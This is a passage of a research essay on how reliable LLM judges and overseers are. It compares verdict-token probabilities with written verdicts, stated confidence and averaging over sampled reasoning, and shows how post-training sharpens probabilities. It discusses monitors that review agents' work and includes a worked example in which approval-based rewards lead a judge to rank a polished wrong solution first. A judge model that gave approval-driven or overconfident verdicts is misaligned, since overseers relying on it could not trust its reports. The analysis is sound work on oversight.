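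A side result of the same study shows that a saturated verdict probability is not evidence of a stable verdict. Xu also ran gpt-oss-120b through a different hosting service, with the same prompt, the same claims and greedy decoding, and the two services returned different verdicts on 62 of the 279 claims. Taken at face value, a probability of 0.99998 means that the judge would answer differently once in 50,000 attempts, yet changing the host altered more than one verdict in five. The hosts may have run the model with slightly different settings, and Xu did not repeat the runs on a single host, so this result doesn't measure how much the judge varies from one run to the next.

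Written confidence was only a little more informative. In the panel of three (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini), average confidence was 0.90 on the 28 claims where the panel wrongly picked a side and 0.93 on 78 claims where picking a side was correct. A rule that accepted every verdict with confidence of at least 0.90 would have accepted 16 of the 28 errors.

Other judges often identified the conflict when Xu asked about it separately. He showed each one the same evidence in a new conversation and asked only whether it contained material support and material refutation. GPT-5.6 Terra identified both sides, with quotations, on 29 of the 44 claims where it had earlier picked one side. Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 28 of 45. On claims where the evidence did point one way and the judge had said so, the two models reported both sides 8% and 12% of the time, respectively. The test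 did not work for gpt-oss-120b, which recognised the conflict on only 56% of the claims it had labelled conflicting. The token probabilities and the successful recognition test therefore come from different models, so it is still unknown whether a judge with a saturated verdict token would also have recognised the conflict.

The labels are also unreliable. In a trial on 20 claims, one reviewer marked three as truly conflicting and the other marked two, with none in common. This makes the error counts uncertain, but the saturation does not depend on the labels.

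### Reading the verdict before any reasoning

If reasoning destroys the signal, a developer might read the verdict probabilities at the first position of the reply. This takes little compute because the model generates no text, and common evaluation tools work this way. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows what goes wrong when the judge would not have begun its reply with a verdict.

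The formula for p(YES) divides by the total probability of the verdict tokens, so the result doesn't show whether that total was small. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.002 and "No" 0.001 because the judge was about to begin with "Let's compare". The formula gives 0.67, which looks like mild approval, although the judge would have opened with something other than a verdict 99.7% of the time.

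Villuri and colleagues gave five open judges pairs of answers in both orders, told them to reply with exactly one character, and checked whether the most probable first token was a verdict. For Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, it nearly always was. For three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, it was something else in at least one order on 12% to 49% of the pairs from JudgeBench, a set of technical questions. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 49% to 32% when the researchers labelled the answers 1 and 2 instead of X and Y, and it was zero on a benchmark of short instruction-following tasks.

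There were 924 such pairs. The researchers compared the verdict in the judges' full replies with a forced reading, which takes whichever verdict token has the higher logit at the first position of the output. When the answers were swapped, the forced reading reversed on 89.7% of the pairs, meaning it picked the same position both times. In 827 of those 829 cases, it picked the answer shown first. In the full replies, the verdicts reversed on 47.5% of the pairs. That is still about what coin tosses would produce, so the judges apparently could not tell which answer was better in either case.

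This also explains why accuracy hardly changed. The two methods differed by less than one point in seven of ten test conditions and by 6.7 points at most. A developer who only wants the judge's picks loses little by using a forced reading, but would badly overestimate the judge's bias toward the first answer if they used it to measure that. All of this evidence comes from Qwen3 models with at most 8 billion parameters and their optional thinking mode switched off. Larger judges may follow the one-character instruction better, or may be even more inclined to start reasoning.

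A judge that gives its verdict first doesn't always stick to it. In samples of 300 pairs per judge where the reply opened with a verdict, two of the four judges tested went on to argue for the other answer in about 5.5% of the cases that could be parsed, while Llama never did.

To avoid the forced reading, a developer can check the most probable first token and let the judge write a full reply only when that token is not a verdict. In these tests, this avoided 85.5% of the generation. But the full reply gives a written verdict, not a probability, and the method does not help with models that always think before answering. Laddha and colleagues could not test such models at the 10-token limit because the models' reasoning used up all the tokens before any verdict appeared.

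### From clamped labels to averaged ones

*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic had a language model judge which of two replies was less harmful and trained a reward model on its choices. When the judge answered without reasoning first, its probabilities for "A" and "B" were fairly well calibrated and worked much better as training labels than the same probabilities rounded to 0 or 1. When it reasoned step by step, the reasoning usually named the better reply outright, so the probabilities came out close to 0 or 1 and were poorly calibrated. A model trained on them learned to give more extreme responses.

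To reduce the overconfidence, Anthropic clamped the probabilities, first to between 20% and 80%, which helped slightly, and then to between 40% and 60%, which helped more and became the final choice. The second range turns a label of 99% into 60% and a label of 1% into 40%. Since nearly all the labels were extreme, nearly all must have ended up at one of those two values. Clamping therefore made the reward model less confident overall, but it could not distinguish close calls from clear ones. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because Anthropic used a purely pretrained judge for the labels without reasoning and one trained on human feedback for the labels with it, and that training may have contributed to the overconfidence.

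*Constitutional AI* notes that proper graded labels would have required several lines of reasoning for each comparison. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, did exactly this for mathematics. Their score is the average verdict probability over $K$ sampled lines:

$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} P(\text{Yes} \mid x, r_i)$$

If three lines of reasoning gave p(YES) values of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.03, the average would be 0.67, but a developer who stopped after the first line would have read 0.99. The lines must be sampled, because greedy decoding would normally produce the same one every time.

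Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma models of 2 to 9 billion parameters as judges and by default averaged each judge's probability over 32 sampled lines of reasoning. On grade-school problems, averaging two lines was enough to beat a single greedy one. In one of their published examples, a solution to a competition problem contained an algebra mistake. A conventional reward model, which outputs a score without writing anything, gave it 0.827. In the line of reasoning that Zhang and colleagues print, the judge finds the mistake and answers "No", but the average over all lines was 0.438, almost exactly 14/32. Another wrong solution scored 0.2498, almost exactly 8/32. These fractions suggest that nearly every line ended with a probability close to 0 or 1, and that the judge missed the algebra mistake in 14 of the 32 lines. If so, a developer who sampled only one line would have had a 44% chance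 of seeing that wrong solution approved with near certainty.

If so, counting the written verdicts would have given nearly the same scores as averaging the probabilities. In the invented case, two approvals out of three also give 0.67. So when a judge reasons first, a developer who can't see token probabilities can recover most of the lost uncertainty by asking repeatedly and counting the verdicts.

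### What averaging costs, and what it cannot fix

Averaging over $K$ lines of reasoning requires generating all $K$ in full for every item. In one experiment on college mathematics, Zhang and colleagues used 32 lines to judge each of 32 candidate solutions, or 1,024 lines per problem. This solved 56.1% of the problems, compared with 53.0% for the conventional reward model. The lines can run in parallel, so averaging mostly adds computation rather than delay, but an overseer that reads long records of agents' work would need that extra computation for every record.

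Small samples take little compute but give imprecise estimates. If 70% of a judge's lines end in approval, an estimate from $K$ lines has a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / K}$, which is 0.26 for three lines, 0.14 for ten and 0.08 for 32. Detecting that the case is doubtful takes fewer lines than measuring how doubtful it is. Two lines would disagree 42% of the time, and ten would all agree only about 3% of the time.

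*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) tested repeated sampling on judges that had to write out their reasoning before picking the better of two answers. For most of the models, calibration error barely improved after about ten runs, and the models tended to become overconfident as the number of runs grew. More runs give a better estimate of how often the judge's reasoning leads to a verdict, which may differ from how often the verdict is right. If a solution contains an error that the judge overlooks every time, every run will approve it and the average will be close to 1. Apollo Research's monitors gave written severity scores, and asking the strongest models again barely helped there either. Wang and colleagues did not try averaging over many explanations, so their finding that explanations often hurt applies to a single explanation per judgment.

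An approach that takes less compute looks for signs of doubt in the reasoning of a single reply. *VERDI* (2026) observes that when a judge is wrong, its reasoning often contradicts its verdict even though the token probability stays near 1.0. The method checks whether the intermediate conclusions agree with the verdict, which verdict the cited evidence favors on balance, and whether the quoted passages exist. A small statistical model then combines these signals into a confidence score. The model has to be fitted on cases with known answers, and a coherent argument from a false premise would presumably pass all three checks.

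Xu's results suggest that such contradictions are common enough to be useful. In one experiment, he had judges list the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra still picked a side on 27 of the conflicting claims, and for 18 of these its list included evidence against that side. Listing the evidence reduced such errors for three of the four judges, but GPT-5.6 Terra also wrongly reported conflict on 20% of the one-sided claims, up from 9%.

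### Overseers that always reason

If an overseer always reasons before answering, its verdict can be read only after the reasoning, when p(YES) will usually be close to 0 or 1. Rules that depend on a confidence threshold then stop working. For example, a rule to review every verdict with more than a 5% chance of being wrong, according to gpt-oss-120b's probabilities, would have sent none of the 279 verdicts to a person, not even the 57 in which the judge picked a side on a claim labelled conflicting. Raising the confidence threshold to 99.99% would not have helped.

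It also matters less whether a developer can see the probabilities. After one line of reasoning, they add almost nothing to a written yes-or-no verdict. They are still useful on a graded scale, where the expected score keeps a small advantage, and for quick first checks by models that can answer without reasoning. Otherwise the money is better spent on more lines of reasoning. A developer who can't afford ten lines for every item could sample two and add more when they disagree. But if 70% of the lines for an item would approve it, the first two would still agree 58% of the time, and the developer would not sample more.

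## Does the gap between asking and measuring close as models grow?

Developers choosing between stated judgments and internal probabilities for future overseers need to know how the choice changes as models grow. Since 2023, linguists have tracked this for one task, telling a correct sentence from an incorrect one. They either measure the string probabilities the model assigns to both sentences or ask the model which sentence is better. The gap is the accuracy of measuring minus the accuracy of asking.

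The gap has narrowed with size in most of the model families tested, and asking now does better than measuring in some of the largest models. The narrowing has come both from better answers and from worse string probabilities.

### The original gap

Hu and Levy gave four tasks to three Flan-T5 models, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 line. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more likely of two last words ("arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the"), judge whether a sentence was good English, and pick the better of two sentences. Each question came in three wordings.

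Direct measurement did best in nearly every case. Asking worked better when the model saw both sentences in one prompt than when it judged them one at a time. The two methods agreed less as the question moved further from plain word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure to answer a question about grammar does not show that it has not learned the grammar.

A preliminary test in Chinese was an exception. GPT-3.5 picked the right sentence about 80% of the time when asked, but assigned it the higher string probability only about 60% of the time. OpenAI had optimised the model for English, and Hu and Levy suggest that it scored isolated Chinese sentences badly and benefited from the extra Chinese text in the prompts. String probability is therefore also an imperfect measure of what a model has learned, because it depends on the text before the sentence.

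The six models were trained in different ways, so comparing them could not show whether the gap changes with size. The OpenAI models, for example, were trained with different amounts of human feedback.

### Answering as an extra task

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, proposed an explanation for the gap that they borrowed from developmental psychology. A young child who gives the wrong answer about a character in a story may have understood the character but not the question. Similarly, a model that has to say which of two sentences is grammatical must, besides knowing the grammar, interpret the question, keep track of both sentences and connect its preference to the label "1" or "2". If small models are worse at these extra steps, the gap should shrink as models grow.

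To test this, Hu and Frank used 13 open models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters and no post-training. For grammar, they measured the gap in log odds, where $a_m$ is the accuracy of measuring and $a_a$ the accuracy of asking:

$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{a_m}{1-a_m} - \log\frac{a_a}{1-a_a}$$

Expressing the gap in log-odds corrects for the limited room for improvement near 100% accuracy. If measuring is 90% accurate and asking is 60% accurate, the gap is 2.20 − 0.41 = 1.79. If a larger model reaches 95% with measuring and 90% with asking, the gap is 2.94 − 2.20 = 0.74.

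The gap was smaller in larger models for word prediction (p = 0.005) and, less convincingly, for grammar (p = 0.046). The grammar gap hardly changed in the Pythia and OLMo families, whose prompted answers were close to guessing at every size tested. Hu and Frank also followed one OLMo model through ten stages of training. Its direct word predictions improved early and then levelled off, while its prompted ones kept improving, which suggests that more training can also narrow the gap. The study used only one prompt wording per task, so some models might have done better with another.

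A second comparison in the same work is closer to the choice between a written verdict and token probabilities. Models completed patterns of digits, either by writing the answer freely or by being scored on which of several listed answers they assigned the highest probability. Accuracy was higher with the listed answers, and this advantage also shrank as models grew (p = 0.009). However, the list itself helps by ruling out all other answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using probabilities instead of written answers.

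A larger model's probabilities can favour a wrong answer more strongly than a smaller model's. One set of puzzles had answers that were intuitive but wrong. For example, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 comes to mind first. The larger models strongly preferred the intuitive answers, while the smallest models slightly favoured the correct ones.

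### One hundred and one languages

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, ran a much broader test, using 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages. The sentences in each pair differ in the ending of one word, as in "The points system acts as a guide" and "The points system act as a guide". They tested 23 models from six families, each before and after post-training. When prompted, a model had to write "1" or "2", so these answers are stated judgments.

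In the Gemma 3 family, the gap narrows as models grow, as expected, most clearly in the seven languages with the most text on the web, which include English, Russian and Spanish. Before post-training, the gap in these languages was 47.3 percentage points for the 1-billion-parameter model and 7.0 points for the 27-billion-parameter model. After post-training, it was 22.8 and 3.8 points.

The first of these falls looks more dramatic than it is. Across all languages, the smallest pretrained model answered 49.6% of the questions correctly, no better than guessing. Its gap therefore shows how its string probabilities compared with chance, and is little evidence of what the model could report.

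In the 36 languages with the least text, the gap for post-trained Gemma 3 was small at every size, with 3.5 points in the smallest model and 4.7 in the largest. But the largest model's string probabilities were right only 61.7% of the time in these languages, so it had little knowledge that its answers could fail to reflect. A small gap can therefore occur when both readouts are poor, as well as when both are good.

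The families also differ. These are the accuracies of the smallest and largest post-trained models in five of them, in percent, averaged over all 101 languages (B stands for billion parameters):

| Model | String probabilities | Prompted answers | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1B | 68.0 | 54.7 | 13.3 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 79.5 | 74.0 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 4, 2B | 72.3 | 63.1 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 76.1 | 82.3 | −6.2 |
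| Llama 3, 1B | 71.0 | 49.6 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 79.2 | 57.3 | 21.9 |
| Qwen 3, 0.6B | 70.4 | 50.3 | 20.1 |
| Qwen 3, 30B | 78.1 | 68.7 | 9.5 |
| Qwen 3.5, 0.8B | 74.3 | 54.4 | 20.0 |
| Qwen 3.5, 35B | 82.4 | 80.5 | 2.0 |

Qwen 3.5 is the best example of the gap closing for a good reason. Both readouts improved with size, the string probabilities by 8 points and the prompted answers by 26, and the gap narrowed with each increase in model size. In Llama 3, both improved by about 8 points, so the gap stayed about the same. The largest Llama 3 model here has only 8 billion parameters, but its small size can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 3 with 4 billion already answered 65.6% of the questions correctly.

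Qwen 3's results were erratic. Its 8-billion-parameter model answered 70.2% of the questions correctly before post-training and 50.7% after. A model that always wrote the same digit would also score about 50%, so the drop may reflect how the model replied more than what it could tell apart.

### Why Gemma 4 reversed

Gemma 4 is the only family in the table whose largest model did better when asked. Comparing it before and after post-training shows where the reversal came from. The middle column gives its string probabilities after a short English sentence naming the language:

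| Gemma 4, 31B | String probabilities | String probabilities after an English cue | Prompted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 85.6 | 88.1 | 84.4 |
| After post-training | 76.1 | 79.8 | 82.3 |

Before post-training, measuring string probabilities was 1.2 points more accurate than asking the model, but afterwards it was 6.2 points less accurate. Both methods had become less accurate, and asking came out ahead only because prompted answers lost 2.1 points while string probabilities lost 9.5. Someone who looked only at the gap might conclude that post-training had taught the model to report what it knows.

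Part of the loss may come from how Chen and Jumelet measured it. They scored the pretrained models on bare sentences and the post-trained ones on the same sentences inside the model's chat format, where an isolated example sentence may be unusual. The effect of the English cue supports this explanation. It raised the post-trained model's accuracy from 76.1% to 79.8% and cut the prompted answers' lead from 6.2 points to 2.6.

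The loss is not just random variation, though. In 14.5% of all pairs, the model preferred the right sentence before post-training and the wrong one afterwards, and only 2.9% went the other way. The pretrained model had usually held the lost preferences less strongly than the ones that survived. (Post-training changes a model's probabilities for several reasons, and Google has not published enough about Gemma 4's to tell which of them applied.)

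The most accurate readout for this model was string probability before post-training, with a cue in the same language as the sentence. It was right 88.4% of the time, but a developer who has only the finished chat model cannot use it.

### Where asking does better

Pasternak's study of word stress also found that asking worked better than measuring in some larger models. He used 282 pairs of sentences and marked the stressed word in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics. The models he tested had 0.6 to 35 billion parameters, and all were post-trained.

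String probabilities beat guessing in every model and beat both kinds of prompt in the smaller models. Forced choice was significantly better than string probability in five combinations of model and prompt, four with Gemma 4 models of at least 12 billion parameters and one with Qwen3.5 27B. Gemma 4 31B scored 95.3% with one forced-choice prompt and 91.7% with another, the two highest scores in the test.

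When Pasternak used random symbols as markers, forced choice was significantly ahead in twelve combinations, up from five. This fits his explanation that unusual-looking text hurts string probabilities more than prompted answers.

Chen and Jumelet's results suggest that post-training may also have contributed to the lead by damaging string probabilities. Among the largest models of their six families, Gemma 4's lost the most string-probability accuracy to post-training, and forced choice also had its widest leads in Gemma 4. Pasternak did not test any model before post-training, so his data cannot show how much of the lead comes from better answers and how much from damaged string probabilities. The results with random symbols favour his explanation, because the symbols changed the sentences but not the models.

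Total size can be a poor guide for extending the trend in his results. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.5 35B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few billion of their parameters for each token. Both did worse than smaller ordinary models in their families, especially when asked for their judgments.

Models did poorly on yes-or-no questions about a single sentence. Their answers were generally less accurate than with forced choice, even in the larger models, and stayed near chance with random symbols. Pasternak allows that better prompts might help. So far, asking has overtaken measuring for comparing two items but not for judging one, and many overseers have only one item to judge.

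Evidence on implied meaning is harder to interpret. People who hear "The movie is good" often infer that it is not excellent. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) tested whether models favour such inferences, using 60 pairs of words like "good" and "excellent", each in 100 sentences. It tested three Flan-T5 models and three Qwen2 models with up to 7 billion parameters. In nearly every condition, models favoured the inference more often when asked than when measured by string probability, and this was true even of small models. Larger Flan-T5 models generally did better when asked, but Qwen2 showed no consistent size trend.

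The design exaggerates the advantage of asking. For string probability, Cho compared "The movie is not excellent" with "The movie is excellent" as continuations of the first sentence. The version with "not" is one word longer, which lowers its probability whatever the model infers. When the models chose between the two sentences, the implied meaning was always option 1, so a model that habitually answered "1" would have scored close to 100%, as some Qwen2 models did. The models also judged the sentences one at a time, which removes the option 1 problem but not the length problem. Calling the inference correct is also questionable, because people draw it readily for some words but only weakly for others, such as "warm" and "hot".

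### Accurate answers without access to the probabilities

A model that answers as accurately as its string probabilities would may not have learned to read those probabilities and report them. Song and colleagues designed their study of grammar to test whether models do this. On 1,048 pairs of sentences, models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better by string probability, and those with 70 billion or more did better when asked. The same crossover therefore appeared in an older set of models, at a much larger size than in Gemma 4.

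The test for access works as follows. For each pair, a model has a direct preference, the difference between the log probabilities of the two sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

It also has a prompted preference, the corresponding difference for the answer tokens "1" and "2", averaged over both sentence orders. If a model can use its own probabilities when it answers, its prompted preferences should follow its direct preferences.

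However, a match between a model's answers and its own probabilities would prove little. Any two models that have learned good English will tend to prefer the same sentences, so one model's answers will partly predict another's probabilities. Song and colleagues therefore correlated each model's prompted preferences with the direct preferences of every model, including itself. They then tested whether a model predicted itself better than its similarity to the others would suggest. The comparisons between nearly identical models were the most useful.

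They found no such advantage. On the 294 pairs that were hard enough to produce disagreement, the correlations never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. Large models' answers agreed better with their own string probabilities, but also with those of other large models. Learning more about English could explain both, without the models having any access to their own probabilities. Repeating the analysis with only the largest models gave the same result.

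In a second experiment, Song and colleagues asked the models which of two words better continued a text, and some of the texts were nonsense or random strings of words. Neither word was correct, so the two methods could not agree merely because both gave the right answer. Again, each model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than expected from its similarity to other models.

Equal accuracy therefore does not make two readouts interchangeable. Suppose that string probabilities and prompted answers are each right on 90% of 400 items, and that they agree only as weakly as Song and colleagues found, with a kappa of 0.25:

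| | Prompted answer right | Prompted answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| String probability right | 333 | 27 |
| String probability wrong | 27 | 13 |

Switching from one readout to the other would leave the accuracy at 90% but change the choice on 54 items. A calibration check on one readout would be little help in judging the other, because they often fail on different items. A person who reviewed the 54 items where the readouts disagree would catch 27 of the 40 errors in the prompted answers, but this only works for minimal pairs, which an overseer seldom has.

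### From grammar to oversight

These trends support asking a judge for its opinion, but they do little to help us choose between its written verdict and the verdict-token probability. Under greedy decoding, the two are equally accurate on yes-or-no questions at every model size, so there is no gap to close. If larger models get better at answering questions, both the written "Yes" and p(YES) become more accurate.

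Hu and Frank distinguish the difficulty of a problem from the extra demands of how it is asked. Larger numbers make arithmetic harder, whereas turning the sum into a story about apples adds a demand unrelated to arithmetic. The shrinking gap shows that larger models cope better with such extra demands. A capable overseer will easily understand the question "Is this proof correct?", but may still be unable to tell whether the proof is correct. Its two readouts would then have similar accuracy because both would often be wrong, as happened with Gemma 3 in the languages with little text.

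The models tested are also a poor sample of future overseers. Those in the 2026 studies have at most 35 billion parameters. Song and colleagues tested a model with 405 billion, but it dates from 2024. Closed models are mostly missing because measuring string probability requires access that their developers rarely give. OpenAI withdrew that access for one GPT-3.5 model two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

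Chen and Jumelet also switched off the thinking mode in models that had one, and they leave open how reasoning would affect the answers. Reasoning gives a model more computation for answering a question but not for assigning a probability to a string, so it would probably favor asking even further. It would also push the verdict-token probabilities toward 0 or 1, as it did in gpt-oss-120b.

When Wang and colleagues tested models as judges, using probabilities helped Llama-3.1-8B more than the stronger GPT-4o, both when the judges scored each answer alone and when they picked the better one. This hints that the gap narrows as models grow, but the two models come from different companies and differ in training as well as size.

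A better test would compare judges from one family, in several sizes and before and after post-training, on the same work with and without reasoning. It would have to report the accuracy of each readout as well as the gap between them, since Gemma 4's gap alone would have been misleading.

It would also have to measure calibration, since accuracy alone cannot reveal overconfidence. The studies of grammar and implied meaning did not do this.

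## How does training distort probabilities and stated confidence?

Post-training can raise a judge's p(YES) for a doubtful solution from 0.6 to 0.99 without teaching it anything about solutions. This effect, called sharpening, occurs because a judge rewarded for correct answers gets the most reward on average by always giving its best answer, however doubtful that answer is.

Wagner and Abend make this argument with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that has learned to guess the next toss well always guesses heads, so it gives "heads" a probability of 1, even if everything it has learned about the coin supports 0.6.

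That 0.6 is the model's belief, its best estimate of the chance that the answer is true. Wagner and Abend argue that the output probability matches the true chance only if the belief is right and the model picks its answers at random in proportion to that belief. Training for accuracy discourages this. They therefore call it a "category error" to treat the resulting overconfidence as a calibration failure, since the training never aimed to make the probability of writing "Yes" equal the chance that "Yes" is true. Training for accuracy no longer conflicts with calibration if the model writes out the probability instead, because "60%" is then its most accurate answer.

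Pretraining pulls in the other direction. A model that gave probability $q$ to the token that actually came next pays a penalty of $-\log q$. If "Yes" comes next in 60% of similar texts and "No" in the rest, the average penalty is $-0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability of "Yes". This is smallest at $q = 0.6$. A pretrained judge should therefore be calibrated to the extent that the verdicts in its training text were true. (If the text records people's guesses about the coin, and everyone sensibly guessed heads, the same penalty pushes $q$ to 1.)

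### How reward and penalty set the new probability

With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, developers look for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the new probability of reply $y$, $\pi_0(y)$ is its probability in the starting model and $r(y)$ is its reward. The KL divergence measures how far the new model has moved, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the best trade-off:

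$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out the proof line by line. It comes down to moving the reward inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\pi(y)} = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The term $\beta\log Z$ does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $J$ is greatest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

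Now take a judge whose belief and starting p(YES) are both 0.6. The standard reward for training reasoning models, as *RL-ARC* (2026) describes it, is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. Over many such cases, "Yes" earns an average of 0.6 and "No" an average of 0.4. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of "Yes" rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × exp(0.2 / 0.1) = 11.1, and p(YES) rises to 0.92. For any belief $p$, the new probability $p'$ follows from

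$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{2p-1}{\beta}\right)$$

| Belief and starting p(YES) | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.992 |
| 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.9994 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99996 |

The new probability always rises with the belief, so the order of the cases and the AUROC do not change. A reviewer who can check a fixed number of verdicts would check the same ones as before. But a rule with a fixed threshold becomes much less reliable. Suppose a developer releases every solution with a p(YES) above 0.95. With $\beta = 0.1$, the trained judge's p(YES) passes that threshold whenever its belief exceeds about 0.62, so some of the released solutions have about a 38% chance of being wrong.

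The example assumes that the judge treats cases the same way whenever its belief about them is the same. If training repeats the same cases until the judge has memorised them, the reward for each verdict is exactly 0 or 1, the exponent grows from 2 to 10, and the probabilities become even more extreme. Real training also stops before it reaches the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that explicit penalties often make little practical difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. So the formula predicts the direction of the distortion better than its size.

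### When approval is the reward

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the same formula holds when the reward $r$ comes from human preferences. But this reward can depend on things other than the truth, and when it does, the ranking is no longer reliable.

Suppose a judge gives a plainly written solution a p(YES) of 0.6 and a polished one 0.4, and both figures match its beliefs. Human raters have no preference between verdicts on the plain solution. On the polished one, they approve of "Yes" 70% of the time and "No" 30% of the time, because the solution looks right to them. After training with $\beta = 0.1$, the plain solution stays at 0.6. The odds for the polished solution rise from 0.67 to 0.67 × exp(0.4 / 0.1) = 36, so its p(YES) becomes 0.97. The worse solution now ranks first, and the judge's written verdict on it has changed from "No"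 to "Yes".

A developer who knows only the final probabilities cannot tell which of these distortions produced them. A correctness reward might have sharpened a belief of 0.65 into a p(YES) of 0.97, or an approval reward might have overridden a belief of 0.4 to produce the same value. Post-training can also reduce accuracy when raters have no such bias, as the drop in Gemma 4's grammar scores suggests.

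### Undoing the distortion with a temperature

If training has only stretched the probabilities, a developer can shrink them again. Temperature correction divides every logit by a number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 flattens the distribution, and for a yes-or-no verdict it divides the log odds by $T$. The developer picks the $T$ that best fits a set of cases with known answers. For the judge in the table with $\beta = 0.1$, a $T$ of 5.5 would turn 0.92 back into 0.61, 0.992 into 0.71, 0.9994 into 0.79 and 0.99996 into 0.86, so a single number corrects most of the distortion in the example. But the correction never changes the order of such verdicts, so it cannot move the polished solution back below the plain one.

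Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, provided early evidence that the probabilities a model assigns to answers can match how often those answers are correct. They studied Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, mostly before any post-training. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' probabilities for the letters were well calibrated. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt, but replacing one option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration.

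Kadavath and colleagues also asked models whether their own answers were true and measured the probability of "True", a verdict-token probability. With examples in the prompt, these probabilities were well calibrated too, although the models tended to find their own answers plausible. This is evidence against rejecting all token probabilities. Pretrained models also kept much of their uncertainty when answering exam questions, whereas Wagner and Abend expect a question to make a model produce its best guess. The models presumably kept this uncertainty because the answers in their training text were mostly correct.

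Models that Anthropic had trained further with human feedback looked badly calibrated at first, but using the same temperature of 2.5 on several tests largely fixed this. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4's confidence in an answer generally matched its chance of being right before post-training, and that post-training weakened this match. Calibration could differ even more between generations of models. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 was right on 93% of the medical exam answers to which it gave an average probability of 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of its answers with similar probabilities.

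Fitting a temperature normally requires known answers, which will be scarce when overseers judge work that people can't check. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) avoids the need for them by using the confidence of a small pretrained model as a guide. With Gemma 3 12B as the guide, the method cut GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0%. It also cut the error of a post-trained Llama-3.1-8B from 25.2% to 5.4% on medical questions. It is less clear whether a small model can guide an overseer on problems that are far too hard for the small model.

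### Why stated confidence once looked better

If training distorts the probability of an answer, a developer might ask the model how sure it is. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that this often worked for the chat models of the time. The study tested two OpenAI models, two versions of Claude and Llama-2-70B-Chat on trivia, science questions and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

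They measured the expected calibration error (ECE), which most later studies also use. One sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. An error of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average. These are the results for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5):

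| Source of the confidence | Trivia | Science | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the model gave the same answer | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| How often it called its answer true | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| Stated confidence in a single guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Stated confidence after listing four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |

Listing several guesses first helped a lot, perhaps because it made the model consider alternatives. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern, but Claude 1 did not. With a single guess, Claude 1's stated confidence was worse calibrated than its answer frequencies on both the science questions and TruthfulQA.

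Better-calibrated confidence was also not always better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Tian and colleagues measured how accurate a model would be if it answered only the questions it was most confident about, averaged over every possible cut-off. On trivia, Llama-2's answer frequencies scored 0.865 on this measure and its stated confidence scored 0.793, so the frequencies would have been a better guide to which answers to review.

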